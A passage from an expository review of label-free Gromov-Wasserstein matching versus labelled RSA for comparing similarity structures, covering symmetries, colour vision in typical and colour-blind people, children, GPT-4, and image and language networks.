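Conversely, every tie between perfect pairings comes from a symmetry. If two pairings both preserve every distance, then going from the first system to the second by one pairing and back by the other also preserves every distance. This round trip is a symmetry of D, so there are exactly as many perfect pairings as symmetries. Transport plans that split an item between partners add no more, since *Discrete Gromov-Wasserstein Duality* (2026) shows that when the GW distance is zero, every optimal plan is a strict pairing that preserves the distances. Splitting an item between two partners would match its zero distance from itself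 with the positive distance between the partners.

In the smallest case, with two items, *Gromov-Wasserstein Barycenters* (2025) shows that matching the structure with itself has two optimal plans, one that keeps the items in place and one that swaps them. The structure contains only one distance, which gives no basis for preferring either plan.

Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*, prove a similar result for two models' entire representation spaces. They show that, without paired examples, the correct map between the spaces is the only candidate if and only if the data have no symmetry. A symmetry here is a rearrangement, other than leaving every point in place, that preserves both the distances and how densely the data lie in each region. They illustrate this with data on a sphere. If the data are spread evenly, every rotation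 and reflection is a symmetry. If the data are concentrated round one point, the rotations about the axis through that point remain, along with some reflections. A second, smaller concentration off that axis leaves a single reflection, and a third can remove that too.

Syrota and colleagues also prove that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can remove every symmetry. Exact symmetry is therefore a special case, although an experimenter can easily create it by spacing stimuli evenly.

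### Near-symmetry

A tiny irregularity removes an exact symmetry, but it helps in practice only if the measurements are precise enough to detect it. For example, four items A, B, C and D might lie on a line at 0, 1, 2.9 and 4. If C were at 3, reversing their order would leave every pairwise distance unchanged. With C at 2.9, the reversal pairs AB = 1 with CD = 1.1 and AC = 2.9 with BD = 3. Each of these gaps of 0.1 occurs twice, once in each direction, so the squared gaps add up to 0.04. A rearrangement like this is called a near-symmetry because it changes the pairwise distances so little that noise can hide the change.

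Suppose a second system has exactly this structure, but we measure its AB and AC as 0.1 too long and its BD and CD as 0.1 too short. Its measured matrix is then a perfect reversal of the first. The wrong pairing has a mismatch of 0 and the right one 0.04, so a solver that finds the best match will choose the wrong one. The wrong pairing fits better whenever the errors in AB and AC add up to over 0.2 more than the errors in BD and CD. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, this happens about 16% of the time. Collecting about four times as many ratings per pair would halve the standard deviation and reduce this to about 2%, so better data helps with a near-symmetry like this one, though not with an exact symmetry.

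How precise the data must be depends on the number of items. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Random Graph Matching in Geometric Models*, studied n points drawn at random from a normal distribution in d dimensions. They made a second set by shuffling the points and adding noise of size σ to each coordinate, then asked when the distances within each set are enough to recover the pairing. When n is large and d is small compared with log n, a suitable method recovers

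- every pair, if σ is much smaller than n^(−2/d), and
- all but a vanishing share of the pairs, if σ is much smaller than n^(−1/d).

For 93 points in three dimensions, these quantities are about 0.05 and 0.22, on a scale where the points have a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. The theorem concerns very large sets, so these values are order-of-magnitude estimates, not cut-offs. Wang and colleagues also prove that no method can do essentially better, even one that uses the coordinates. So for irregular sets like these, matching from distances alone works almost as well as matching with the coordinates.

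The larger quantity is roughly the distance from a typical point to its nearest neighbour, and the smaller one is roughly the smallest distance between any two points in the set. So as noise grows, the first errors are swaps between near neighbours. These swaps are also near-symmetries, but they are fairly harmless because they confuse shades that look almost the same, whereas reversing a line of shades confuses dark with light.

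### What a labelled correlation cannot separate

A relabelling lowers the RSA correlation unless the exchange is a symmetry, but a distortion lowers it too. The correlation with the first observer is 0.93 for an observer with grey patches A and B exchanged, and also 0.93 for one who has every patch in order but C at 1.5. Label-free matching separates the two cases. It exchanges A and B in the first, with a mismatch of 0, and pairs every patch with itself in the second, with a mismatch of 6.75.

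The correlation is also a poor guide to the matching rate. In 2025, Kawakita and colleagues simulated pairs of structures that all had a correlation of about 0.7. Some pairs matched almost perfectly, and others no better than chance. The correlation averages over all pairs of items, while the best match between two structures may depend on a few local differences.

Whether a difference counts as a relabelling can also depend on which items we test. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes a model with four neurons whose preferred directions are spaced 90 degrees apart around a circle. Turning all four preferred directions by the same angle relabels the circle, since each direction now evokes the activity that another direction evoked before. A readout turned by the same angle still recovers every direction perfectly,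 so both versions can do the same job.

Suppose both versions are tested on only four directions, 90 degrees apart. If the neurons' preferred directions coincide with the test directions, all six distances between activity patterns are √2. If they lie halfway between the test directions, the patterns for neighbouring directions are 1 apart and those for opposite directions are √2 apart, which gives the square again. No pairing of the four items turns one matrix into the other, and under every pairing the squared differences between the six distances sum to about 0.69. Relabelling the whole circle turns one version into the other, but on these four items the difference looks like a distortion.

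### Inversions need an outside anchor

Label-free matching pairs each row of one matrix with a row of the other. To call the exchange of A and D an inversion, we must also know that row A in both matrices comes from the same grey patch, which we know if both observers were shown the same stimuli. If one observer had rated greys and the other musical notes, an exact match would show that the two structures have the same shape, but neither would be inverted relative to the other.

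For the square, shared stimuli are not enough to identify the correct pairing. An observer with A and C exchanged produces the same matrix as one without, even with the stimuli in the same order, so matching the stimuli by label cannot detect the exchange. We would need evidence other than the matrix and the colour names. Knowing the true partner of A reduces the eight perfect pairings to two. Knowing the partner of C as well doesn't help, because the reflection that exchanges B and D leaves both A and C in place. Knowing the partners of A and B leaves only one pairing.

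One possible anchor is information about the items' features. Demetci, Redko and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting invariances and introducing priors in Gromov-Wasserstein distances*, point out that a handwritten 6 turned upside down becomes a 9. Turning the figure doesn't change the distances between its points, so the GW distance cannot tell the two digits apart. When they matched images from two collections of handwritten digits, GW tended to confuse 6 with 2, probably because one is close to a mirror image of the other. They added a term to the objective that matches the pixels of the two collections along with the images. This reduced the confusion, and adding information about which pixels correspond reduced it further.

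Extra features can break the tie only if they lack the symmetry themselves. Xu and Kanan observe that for equally spaced stimuli, features that rotate with the stimuli leave the tie unchanged.

Additional relations can also anchor a match. In the 2025 study, Kawakita and colleagues suggest also asking people to compare experiences across the senses, such as colours with musical tones, because an experience with more relations is easier to identify uniquely. Suppose a fifth item lies close to corner A of the square and equally far from B and D. Only two of the eight symmetries still preserve every distance, and one of them is the reflection that swaps B and D. Moving the fifth item closer to B than to D removes that reflection. Whether human colour experience has such irregularities is an empirical question that the psychologist Stephen Palmer examined in 1999.

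Even a unique match that pairs every stimulus with itself shows only that the stimuli occupy the same positions in both structures. Kawakita and colleagues treat this as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences. They note that a language model's colour structure can match people's, but do not conclude that the model is conscious. The philosopher Keith Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, uses the same example to dispute reports that the research shows people see the same colours.

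### Interpreting the correlation, GW distance and matching rate

In the 2024 study by Kawakita and colleagues, people with typical colour vision had a correlation of 0.77 with GPT-4 and 0.71 with LAB, a standard mathematical model of colour differences. Going by RSA alone, the two models seem about equally close to people, but the matching rates were 91.4% for GPT-4 and 4.3% for LAB, the latter not far above chance.

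A GW distance needs a baseline, because noise keeps it above zero even for two measurements of the same system. In the 2025 study, the baseline was the distance between groups of people with the same type of colour vision. Distances between typical and colour-blind groups were consistently higher than this baseline for either type.

In the table below, "near baseline" means about as low as for repeated measurements of one system. The table applies when both systems received the same stimuli and the solver has found the best pairing.

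| Correlation | GW distance | Matching rate | What this supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Near baseline | High | The same items occupy the same positions in one structure | An exchange along an exact symmetry; whether the experiences are the same |
| High | Near baseline | Low | The structures agree, but a symmetry or near-symmetry makes the pairing unreliable | Whether any items have exchanged places |
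| Low | Near baseline | Low | A relabelling | Which items moved, if the structure also has symmetries |
| High | Above baseline | High | A distortion that leaves the items in place | Whether the difference affects what the system does |
| High | Above baseline | Low | Broad agreement with differences in detail | Whether items have exchanged places or only shifted |
| Low | Above baseline | Low | A difference in structure that no re-pairing removes | Whether the structures are unrelated, or one is a relabelled and distorted copy of the other |

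## Colour: people, colour-blind people and language models

Kawakita and colleagues (2025) tried label-free matching on people whose colour vision differs in a known way. They asked whether two groups with the same type of colour vision would match each other, and whether a group with typical colour vision would match a colour-blind group.

The researchers recruited 488 people from the general population and 548 who described themselves as colour-blind. All were native English speakers who took part online, on their own screens. In each trial, participants saw two coloured discs on a grey background for a quarter of a second, then rated how different they looked. The researchers discarded people who did not finish, who failed attention checks, or whose ratings changed too much when they saw the same pairs again. The self-described colour-blind participants also took an Ishihara test, which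 asks people to read numbers made of coloured dots on a series of plates. Sixteen of the plates require typical colour vision, so the researchers excluded anyone who read more than 80% of them. Another 12 had shifted colours that colour-blind people can read, which helped to catch people who were pretending to be colour-blind. This left 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people, most of whom probably had some degree of red-green deficiency.

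Nobody rated more than 162 of the 4,371 pairs (counting each colour paired with itself), so the researchers pooled ratings across people. For each group, they drew 128 people at random, took 75 ratings from each, and fitted an embedding to the resulting 9,600 ratings, or about two per pair. They also tried groups of 16, 32 and 64, but only groups of 128 matched clearly above chance in every draw. For each kind of comparison, they made 20 random draws of two groups. The table gives the average matching rates over the 20 draws and the labelled correlation from one of them.

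| Groups compared | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-5 | Correlation in one draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical and typical | 51% | 83% | 94% | 0.88 |
| Colour-blind and colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% | 0.91 |
| Typical and colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% | 0.66 |
| Guessing | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% | |

Within each type of vision, about half the colours were matched to their exact counterparts, and nearly all had theirs among the five likeliest partners. A press release from the University of Tokyo says that red mapped either to the same red or to a similar reddish colour. Such errors are expected, since *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry* reports swaps between near-identical shades in this set too. The rate of exact matches also varied between draws, and was only 38% in the draw that gave the correlation of 0.88. The 20 draws are not independent experiments, because there were only 257 colour-blind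 participants and every draw of two colour-blind groups divided almost the same people in a new way.

Between typical and colour-blind groups, the solver correctly matched only three or four of the 93 colours on average. The top-5 rate was barely better than guessing, so the errors were not just confusions between neighbouring shades. Yet the correlation with colours paired by label was 0.66, and someone who had run only RSA might well have reported that the two groups see colours in broadly the same way.

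### Why typical and colour-blind groups did not match

Noisy ratings cannot explain the failure, because colour-blind groups of the same size matched each other slightly better than typical groups did. Kawakita and colleagues say a local difference probably caused it. Reddish and greenish colours lie close together in the colour-blind groups' embeddings but far apart in the typical groups' embeddings, while the rest of the arrangement looks similar.

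A difference between reds and greens can stop blues from matching blues, as an invented example shows.

| Pair | Typical observer | Colour-blind observer |
|---|---|---|
| Red and green | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Yellow and blue | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Each of the other four pairs | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Pairing each colour with itself gives a mismatch of 4.24, most of which comes from comparing 2.2 with 0.4. If we instead pair the typical observer's red and green with the colour-blind observer's yellow and blue, and the typical observer's yellow and blue with the colour-blind observer's red and green, the mismatch falls to 3.60. It falls because the longest distance in one structure now corresponds to the longest in the other. No pairing has a lower mismatch, yet this one matches no colour with itself. Even yellow and blue are paired wrongly, although they are exactly as far apart for both observers.

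A near-symmetry can also produce a low matching rate, even when the two structures hardly differ. Red-green colour blindness tends to create one, because the closer together red and green are, the less swapping them changes the distances. For someone who could not tell them apart at all, the swap would be an exact symmetry. But a near-symmetry in the colour-blind structure would also interfere with matching one colour-blind group to another, yet 57% of the colours matched in that comparison. The GW distance also counts against this explanation, because a near-symmetry alone would not have raised it above the baseline.

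So the two structures differ, but the matching rate does not show by how much. In the invented example, the rate drops from 100% to zero as soon as the wrong pairing fits slightly better than the right one, and a much larger distortion could not lower it further. The GW distance is a better guide to the size of the difference.

Some of the difference may come from the procedure. The colour-blind participants used a later version of the task, which placed the discs differently and had a scale from −4 to +4, without a zero, instead of 0 to 7. Both scales have eight steps, but people may use a scale differently when it has a negative and a positive half. Every comparison between types of vision therefore mixed the two versions of the task, while comparisons within a type did not. I doubt that the new scale explains much of the result, because it is hard to see why it would bring reds and greens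 in particular closer together. Giving the later version to people with typical vision would settle the question.

### Groups and individuals

The matches between typical groups are weaker evidence about individuals than they may seem. The researchers drew both groups at random from one pool of people, so the groups' average ratings should agree whatever mix of colour experiences the pool contains.

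Anna's and Ben's structures are the same except that red and green are swapped. If 95% of a population rate colours as Anna does and 5% as Ben does, the average difference between red and orange is 1.15, compared with 1 for Anna alone, and the other averages are similarly close to hers. Comparing the averages of two large groups from this population would match red with red and green with green, and would not reveal the people like Ben.

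An even mixture would be easier to notice. If half the population were like Anna and half like Ben, red and green would both be, on average, 2.5 from orange and 4 from blue. Swapping red and green would leave the average structure unchanged, even though it would change both Anna's and Ben's, so a solver could not tell which was which. The high rates between typical groups are evidence against a mixture this even, but they are compatible with a small minority of people whose colours are swapped.

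Finding such people would require matching individuals. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that this would take more than 4,000 ratings from each person, almost as many as there are pairs of colours. Their participants with typical vision gave 324 ratings in about 40 minutes, and at that pace 4,000 would take about eight hours. The researchers planned to collect such data in future work.

### Children and adults

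With fewer colours, one person can rate every pair. *Comparing color qualia structures through a similarity task in young children* (Moriguchi, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025) used a four-point scale and nine colours, which make only 36 pairs of different colours. It tested Japanese children aged 3 to 12, Chinese children aged 6 to 8 and Japanese adults. The task needed very little language, and about half of the three-year-olds completed a touch-panel version and gave reliable answers.

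The structures were similar across ages and in both countries. Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) quotes Moriguchi as surprised by this, because children's understanding and use of colour names change a great deal with age. This reverses Locke's case, since the use of names changed while the similarity structure stayed much the same. Ratings of a few colour pairs did differ with age and gradually approached the adult pattern, which Moriguchi and colleagues took as a sign of subtle changes in the structure behind colour experience.

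These were labelled comparisons. One analysis correlated each participant's ratings with the adult average, and another tested whether the rating of each pair changed with age. A child whose red and green were swapped would have correlated less with the adult average, but so would a child who was not paying attention.

Bosten and Franklin argue that inattention and other noise could account for all the age differences. They simulated each child by picking a random adult from the same data and making that adult's ratings noisier. They replaced a share of the ratings with random ones, from 20% for three-year-olds down to 5% for twelve-year-olds, and added further variation that was also larger for younger children. The simulated children showed the same age trends as the real ones, although their underlying colour similarities were still those of adults.

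This happens because ratings on a four-point scale can't go below 1 or above 4. Suppose adults always give some pair a 1. A child who sees the colours the same way can err only upwards. Random answers average 2.5, so a three-year-old who answers randomly 20% of the time will average 1.3, and a twelve-year-old who does so 5% of the time will average about 1.08. The ratings approach the adult value with age, even though the children are only becoming more careful.

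In a published reply, Moriguchi and colleagues maintained that children's colour structure is similar to adults'. The simulation doesn't really undermine that claim, because each simulated child is an adult with added noise. If the simulation fits the real children, they too may have much the same structure as adults. But the objection seriously weakens the evidence that the structure changes as children grow up.

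Label-free matching of children with adults would need a control like the one in the study of colour blindness, in this case matching two groups of children with each other.

Bosten and Franklin also object to calling the results structures of qualia. Researchers had applied multidimensional scaling to colour similarity judgments for decades, including those of children and of people with different types of colour vision, and had described their subject as colour appearance or representation. Bosten and Franklin note that models of basic colour signals at an early stage of vision account well for the resulting arrangements of colours. The visual system represents colour in the cones of the eye, in the pathways from the retina and in many parts of the cortex, and a change at any of these levels could alter someone's ratings.

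The same is true of colour blindness, which usually begins with missing or altered cone pigments. Label-free matching compares the ratings at the end of this chain, so it can show that two groups' ratings have different structures, but not where in the visual system the difference arises.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The first comparisons of colour in people and language models used labels. *Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) describes one from 2021, in which Abdou and colleagues studied models trained only on text. Using RSA and linear probes (simple functions fitted to predict a property from a model's activations), they showed that these models capture part of the geometry of LAB. Marjieh and colleagues later asked language models to rate the similarity of pairs from a set of 23 colours, and found correlations of up to 0.8 with people's ratings.

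Kawakita and colleagues (2024) pointed out that such a correlation is hard to interpret without a baseline. A language model's high correlation with people's ratings is not very impressive if a simple formula for colour differences does almost as well. They therefore compared people with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two formulas, using both RSA and label-free matching.

The researchers gave each model two colours as hex codes and asked it to rate the pair on the 0-to-7 scale that people had used. A hex code specifies how much red, green and blue light a screen should emit, so FF0000 is full red with no green or blue. The researchers asked for only a number, collected five ratings of every pair from each model and averaged them.

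Hex codes contain the colour's coordinates, so a model could convert them to numbers and calculate how far apart they are without having learned anything about how colours look to people. The RGB baseline does this by taking the straight-line distance between the red, green and blue values. The LAB baseline uses a more elaborate formula designed to approximate the differences that people see. The table compares each of these systems, as well as colour-blind people, with people who have typical vision.

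| Compared with people with typical vision | Correlation | Matching rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Colour-blind people | 0.57 | 7.5% |

If GPT-4 had only calculated distances in RGB or LAB, it would have matched people about as badly as those formulas did. GPT-4 Vision, which was given patches of colour instead of codes, matched people nearly as well as the text version, so the result does not depend on the codes.

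GPT-4's rate of 91.4% isn't directly comparable with the average of 51% between two groups of people in the 2025 study, because the human structure in the 2024 study was much less noisy. The 2024 study averaged the ratings of all 426 participants with typical vision, about 16 raters per pair, whereas each group of 128 in the 2025 study supplied only about two ratings per pair. A fair test of whether GPT-4 is more like people than people are like one another would need a second human sample measured as precisely as the one in the 2024 study.

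LAB has a higher correlation with people than GPT-3.5 does, but GPT-3.5 has the higher matching rate. Unlike GPT-3.5's errors, LAB's did not tend to pair similar colours. Kawakita and colleagues conclude that colour formulas do not adequately capture the structure of human colour similarity.

A near-chance matching rate is weaker evidence for LAB than it was for colour-blind people. Colour-blind groups matched each other, which showed that their structure was irregular enough for the method to work. LAB's distances come from a formula and are the same every time, so matching LAB to itself would test only for exact symmetries, not for how much noise or distortion the method could tolerate. LAB may differ from human judgments in many places, or only slightly but in a way that makes some wrong arrangement of the colours fit a little better than the right one. Comparing the mismatch under the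 labelled pairing with the mismatch under the solver's pairing would help to distinguish these possibilities. If the two were nearly equal, the low matching rate would be little guide to how much LAB and human judgments differ.

The study also matched GPT-4's answers rather than its activations, which were unavailable to the researchers in January 2024. They told GPT-4 in the prompt that people had described the colours, so its ratings may be predictions of what people would say. Kawakita and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may not represent colours internally as people do. They add that the participants spoke English and that most of the training text was presumably in English, which may have contributed to the close match. The match is good evidence that GPT-4 could reproduce the pattern of English speakers' colour judgments in fine detail, but it doesn't rule out hidden differences between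 GPT-4's internal representations and theirs.

GPT-3.5 and this version of GPT-4 date from 2023, and the results should not be taken as a description of current language models.

### Networks that process images

Researchers can compare activations directly in an open image network. In *Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*, Nadler, Darragh-Ford and colleagues (2023) tested how well networks' colour representations predict the similarity judgments people gave in an online survey. The networks, which included convolutional networks and vision transformers, diverged strikingly from these human judgments.

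Wickramanayaka and Oizumi extended the label-free approach to image networks in 2025. According to Igali and Shamoi, Wickramanayaka and Oizumi compared sixteen networks with human colour similarity judgments, using both RSA and Gromov-Wasserstein matching, and found that CLIP came closest to the fine structure of those judgments.

The network that best matches human colour similarity can change with the human data used for comparison. Igali and Shamoi compared eleven image networks with a model of colour naming based on a survey of 2,496 people. In this naming model, a colour can belong partly to several of 86 categories, such as red and dark red, and two colours are similar if they belong to the same categories to similar degrees. The researchers showed each network 330 standard colour samples, both as flat patches and as shaded spheres, and compared its similarity structure with the naming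 model's using RSA. Masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in missing parts of images, came closest. On the spheres, they reached a correlation of 0.67, against 0.58 for the best of the other networks. The gap widened when the researchers removed the part of the agreement that LAB distances could account for, leaving correlations of 0.47 and 0.28.

The two versions of CLIP in this comparison reached 0.53 and 0.56 on the spheres, but only about 0.4 on the flat patches. The masked autoencoders scored almost the same on both. So how closely a network's colour structure resembles people's depends partly on whether people judged similarity or chose names, and partly on how the researchers displayed the colours.

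Igali and Shamoi also tested how well the networks separated the colour categories, and all eleven networks performed similarly on this coarser test. That test alone would therefore have missed differences that the similarity structures revealed. But the comparison used labels, so it cannot show whether any of the differences were relabellings.

*Alignment and Refinement*, a conference poster from 2026, also uses a labelled comparison. It examines 21 networks, some trained only on images and others on images and language, to see how language affects their colour categories. Many more colour studies have compared representations using labels than have matched them without labels.

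| Study | What it compared | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Kawakita and colleagues, 2025 | Typical and colour-blind groups | Label-free and labelled |
| Kawakita and colleagues, 2024 | People, language models and colour formulas | Label-free and labelled |
| Wickramanayaka and Oizumi | People and sixteen image networks | Label-free and labelled |
| Moriguchi and colleagues | Children and adults | Labelled |
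| Abdou and colleagues | Text-only language models and LAB | Labelled |
| Marjieh and colleagues | People and language models | Labelled |
| Nadler and colleagues | People and image networks | Labelled |
| Igali and Shamoi | Image networks and a model of colour naming | Labelled |
| *Alignment and Refinement* | Image networks with and without language training | Labelled |

### A known difference in perception

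The difference between typical and colour-blind groups is the only difference between people in these studies that comes from label-free matching. It was not hidden, because Kawakita and colleagues had already used an Ishihara test to select the colour-blind participants. That test is also behavioural, and it is much quicker than collecting thousands of similarity ratings. They showed that the difference also appears in the relations among colours, with the names removed.

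In the colour-blind groups' similarity structure, reds and greens were closer together than they are for everyone else, and the GW distance was above the baseline. The difference was therefore not an inversion, in which reds and greens change places. An inversion would have kept them as far apart as they are for everyone else, so the best pairing would have matched reds with greens and the GW distance would have stayed near the baseline.

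## Objects and concepts: people, vision models and language models

Objects and concepts vary in many more ways than colours, which vary in only a few, such as hue, lightness and saturation. Sets of objects and concepts are also rarely as regular as a colour circle. For both reasons, each object or concept might be easier to identify from its similarities to the others. A dog is similar to a wolf, less similar to a horse and very different from a hammer, and hardly any other concept has the same pattern of similarities to everything else.

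### Translating concepts by their relations

Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, contrast an "external grounding" account, in which a concept gets its meaning from its connection to the world, with a "conceptual web" account, in which it gets its meaning from its relations to the other concepts in the same system. The web account makes it hard to see how two people could share any concept, since no two people's other concepts are exactly alike. Goldstone, Feng and Rogosky (2005), in *Connecting concepts to the world and each other*, ask how we can tell that two people both have a concept of dog, gold or car when they know different things about them.

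Goldstone and Rogosky's answer was ABSURDIST (Aligning Between Systems Using Relations Derived Inside Systems for Translation), another approximate solver for the matching problem. It is a neural network model with one unit for every possible pairing of a concept in one system with a concept in the other. Units inhibit each other if they would give one concept two partners, and excite each other if their pairings fit together, for example when dog and wolf are about as far apart in one system as their proposed partners are in the other. As the network runs, the units for pairings that fit with many others become more active and suppress the units for conflicting pairings.

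In Goldstone and Rogosky's simulations, the similarities within each system were enough to find the translation. The model could also use external evidence that two concepts correspond, and the two kinds of information reinforced each other. Indiana University's *Making Comparisons* reports that combining them can dramatically improve translation. In the square described earlier, if external evidence matches two neighbouring corners, the matches for the other two follow.

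Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, asked whether real systems of concepts are similar enough to be matched by their structure alone. They took one system from text, in which words are similar if they occur in similar contexts, and another from images, in which objects are similar if they tend to appear with the same things. Both contained the same concepts, so the correct pairing was known. They measured how well the two sets of similarities agreed under that pairing, then shuffled it to varying degrees and measured again. Agreement tended to fall as more concepts were mismatched. A child who knows how things look and how people use words might therefore work out some names without anyone pointing at the objects.

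Schnaus and colleagues ran a similar test in 2025 with photographs and their captions. At each level of shuffling, they drew 100 random pairings and measured how much each item's nearest neighbours in the vision model overlapped with those in the language model. The overlap fell steadily as they shuffled more. It also fell when the networks were untrained, with random weights. Presumably photographs that look alike often have captions with words in common, and even an untrained network preserves some of this similarity. The decline alone is therefore weak evidence that two systems have learned the same concepts.

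A search may not find the correct pairing of concepts, even if that pairing fits better than every shuffled pairing it is compared with. Ten concepts allow 3,628,800 pairings, so if the correct one fits better than 99.9% of them, about 3,600 others still fit at least as well. A comparison with a few hundred shuffled pairings could easily include none of those.

How easily systems align also depends on which concepts they contain. In *Systems alignment in concept learning*, Aho, Love and Roads (2023) suggest that the concepts children acquire early are easy to align because the relations between closely related concepts are particularly stable from one system to another. They then built models that chose sets of concepts with the same structural features, and found that these sets made it easier to learn new concepts. This shows that early vocabularies suit alignment, but not that children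 learn words this way. *Aligning to learn*, the abstract of an ICLR workshop talk, goes further and reports that children appear to align systems when they learn names for objects, and that adults do so spontaneously even when it doesn't help them.

### Matching items and matching categories

Suppose a solver pairs each system's cat with the other's dog, and each system's car with the other's truck. The item-level matching rate is 0% because no item is paired with its correct partner, but the category-level rate is 100% because every animal is paired with an animal and every vehicle with a vehicle.

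Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues measured both rates for people and image networks in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks*. They used 1,854 objects from THINGS, a collection of photographs of nameable things. They took the human structure from an embedding fitted to 4.7 million odd-one-out choices, and the networks' structure from the final layer's activations for the same photographs.

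The 24 trained networks had learned in different ways:

- Supervised networks learn to give each image the category name that people gave it.
- CLIP networks learn which caption belongs to which image.
- Contrastive image-only networks learn to represent altered versions of one photograph similarly.
- Masked autoencoders, which also use only images, learn to fill in missing parts.

Five of the supervised networks had first trained on images alone. The table gives approximate results for the plan with the lowest GW distance.

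| Training | Labelled correlation with people | Items matched | Categories matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, best networks | 0.5 | 20% | 50% |
| Supervised, best networks | 0.4–0.45 | 10% | Over 40% |
| Contrastive, images only | 0.4 | Chance | Chance |
| Masked autoencoder, images only | 0.1 | Chance | Chance |

Chance accuracy is about 0.05% for items. For categories it is about 15%, because some of the 20 categories contain many more objects than others. The best single result was 26.2%, or 486 objects, for a CLIP network whose incorrect matches were mostly to objects with related meanings.

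RSA barely distinguishes the contrastive networks from the supervised ones, but label-free matching separates the contrastive networks from the best supervised ones. Takahashi and colleagues conclude that linguistic information, in which they include category names, is critical for a fine-grained match with people. However, most of the other networks trained with names or captions also scored at chance, so chance results are not unique to image-only training. The comparison also did not control for architecture or training data, and the three CLIP networks that the researchers single out were not trained on the largest sets of images. The human data may also favour language because, as Takahashi and colleagues note, the odd-one-out task encourages people to judge meaning rather than appearance.

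The researchers also picked the plan with the highest matching rate from each network's 500. Most networks trained with names or captions had a plan that matched around 10% of items, while the best image-only network reached 1.46%. Picking plans this way uses the labels, so the researchers compared the results with the best of 500 random plans. For many networks, the solver had found a partly correct plan but selected another that had a lower GW distance and matched hardly any items. More searching would help only if there were an undiscovered plan with an even lower GW distance and more correct pairs.

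Noise in the human data could also lower the matching rates. If the choices were spread evenly, the average pair of objects appeared together in only about eight trials. Matching an embedding built from half the choices to one built from the other half would show how many objects the human data can identify. If the two halves matched at 30%, the best CLIP network would be doing nearly as well as the data allow, whereas at 90% something other than noise would have to explain most of its shortfall.

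### Clusters without a match

The structure of the image-only networks was more human-like than one would expect from their matching rates. When Takahashi and colleagues clustered each network's activations, the contrastive networks' clusters agreed with human categories about as well as the supervised networks' clusters did. Contrastive networks matched about 25% of categories in the plans with the highest category-level matching rates, but were at chance in the plans with the lowest GW distance.

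A network can form the right clusters and still fail to match people at the category level. The clustering analysis uses the labels to check whether the objects that people call animals lie together, but matching has to identify the animal cluster from distances alone. If a network formed separate clusters for animals, tools and food, each with the same internal arrangement and all equally far apart, its clusters would agree perfectly with human categories. Yet swapping whole clusters would leave the distances unchanged, so matching could not tell which cluster was which. The contrastive networks may have a weaker version of this problem, or they may place the clusters differently from people.

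Masked autoencoders were the least human-like of the trained networks here, although they were the closest to human colour names in Igali and Shamoi's comparison, described in the previous section. Training that gives a network a human-like structure for colours may not give it one for objects.

### What people see and what they describe

Two similarity structures from the same people can also match only coarsely. In *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception*, Liao, Sawayama and Xiao (2024) generated 72 realistic images of materials. Half showed soaps, rocks or squishy toys, and half showed blends, such as something midway between a soap and a rock. Sixteen participants arranged the images on a screen so that similar materials lay close together. They also described each image, giving the material's name, colour, optical and mechanical properties, and surface texture.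 A language model turned each description into a vector, so each participant had one similarity structure from the arrangement and another from the descriptions.

The average structures correlated at 0.74, but label-free matching paired only nine of the 72 images correctly. For individual participants, it paired between one and five correctly. Guessing would get about one. When the averages were matched, most errors were between materials that looked alike, and the blends matched worst, especially those made from rocks. When Liao and colleagues removed the material names from the descriptions, the correlation fell to 0.50, so names such as "soap" and "crystal" had produced much of the broad agreement.

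Liao and colleagues conclude that words capture the broad qualities of materials but may not convey finer visual differences. That is plausible, particularly for blends with no ordinary name. But showing how much of the shortfall is noise would require matching two groups' visual arrangements with each other. Participants varied in how they arranged the images, and one person's arrangement correlated on average at only 0.41 with the average of the others', compared with 0.57 for descriptions. The vectors also depend on the language model, although a different one improved the match only slightly.

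The researchers also matched the visual arrangements to a version of CLIP. The correlation was 0.68, and the matching rate was 15.3% (11 images). CLIP therefore fitted people's visual judgments about as well as people's own descriptions did, but neither comparison reliably matched individual images.

### Blind matching of images and words

In *It's a (Blind) Match!*, Schnaus and colleagues compared vision models directly with language models, without human similarity judgments. For each class of images, such as cats, they averaged a vision model's vectors for all the images and, separately, a language model's vectors for several phrases naming the class. They then hid which image average belonged to which name and matched them without using labels. The averaging still depended on labels, because people had already sorted the images into classes.

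Ten classes were few enough to check every pairing. Most of the more than 30 vision models did better than the 10% expected from guessing. The best were DINOv2 models, which learn from images alone. One matched 80% of the classes in one set of images. Another set with the same ten classes gave a perfect match, though with a different language model. Training method affected the results more than model size.

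DINOv2's success is consistent with the failure of other image-only networks on THINGS. Averaging many images removes much of what is peculiar to each photograph, and ten classes such as cats and trucks are much easier to tell apart than the 1,854 objects in THINGS. DINOv2's result still shows that an image network can share broad structure with a language model without learning from names or captions.

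For larger sets, the researchers chose classes from two collections of 100 classes each. They used the correct pairing to find the classes whose similarities agreed best across the two models, then tested whether a solver could recover the pairing without labels. The solver matched some sets accurately, mostly those with fewer than 40 classes. For most set sizes, CLIP did best, while DINOv2's accuracy fell more sharply as sets grew in one collection.

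Selecting classes this way can produce matches by chance when the sets are small. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten classes from 100. If two structures had nothing in common, the correct pairing of ten classes would still be the best-fitting one in about one set out of 3,628,800, so nearly five million of these sets would match perfectly. With 30 classes, the expected number of chance matches is only about one ten-millionth, so chance cannot explain accurate matches of that size. These matches show that some fairly large groups of concepts have much the same structure in both models, but not how well a group chosen without the labels would match.

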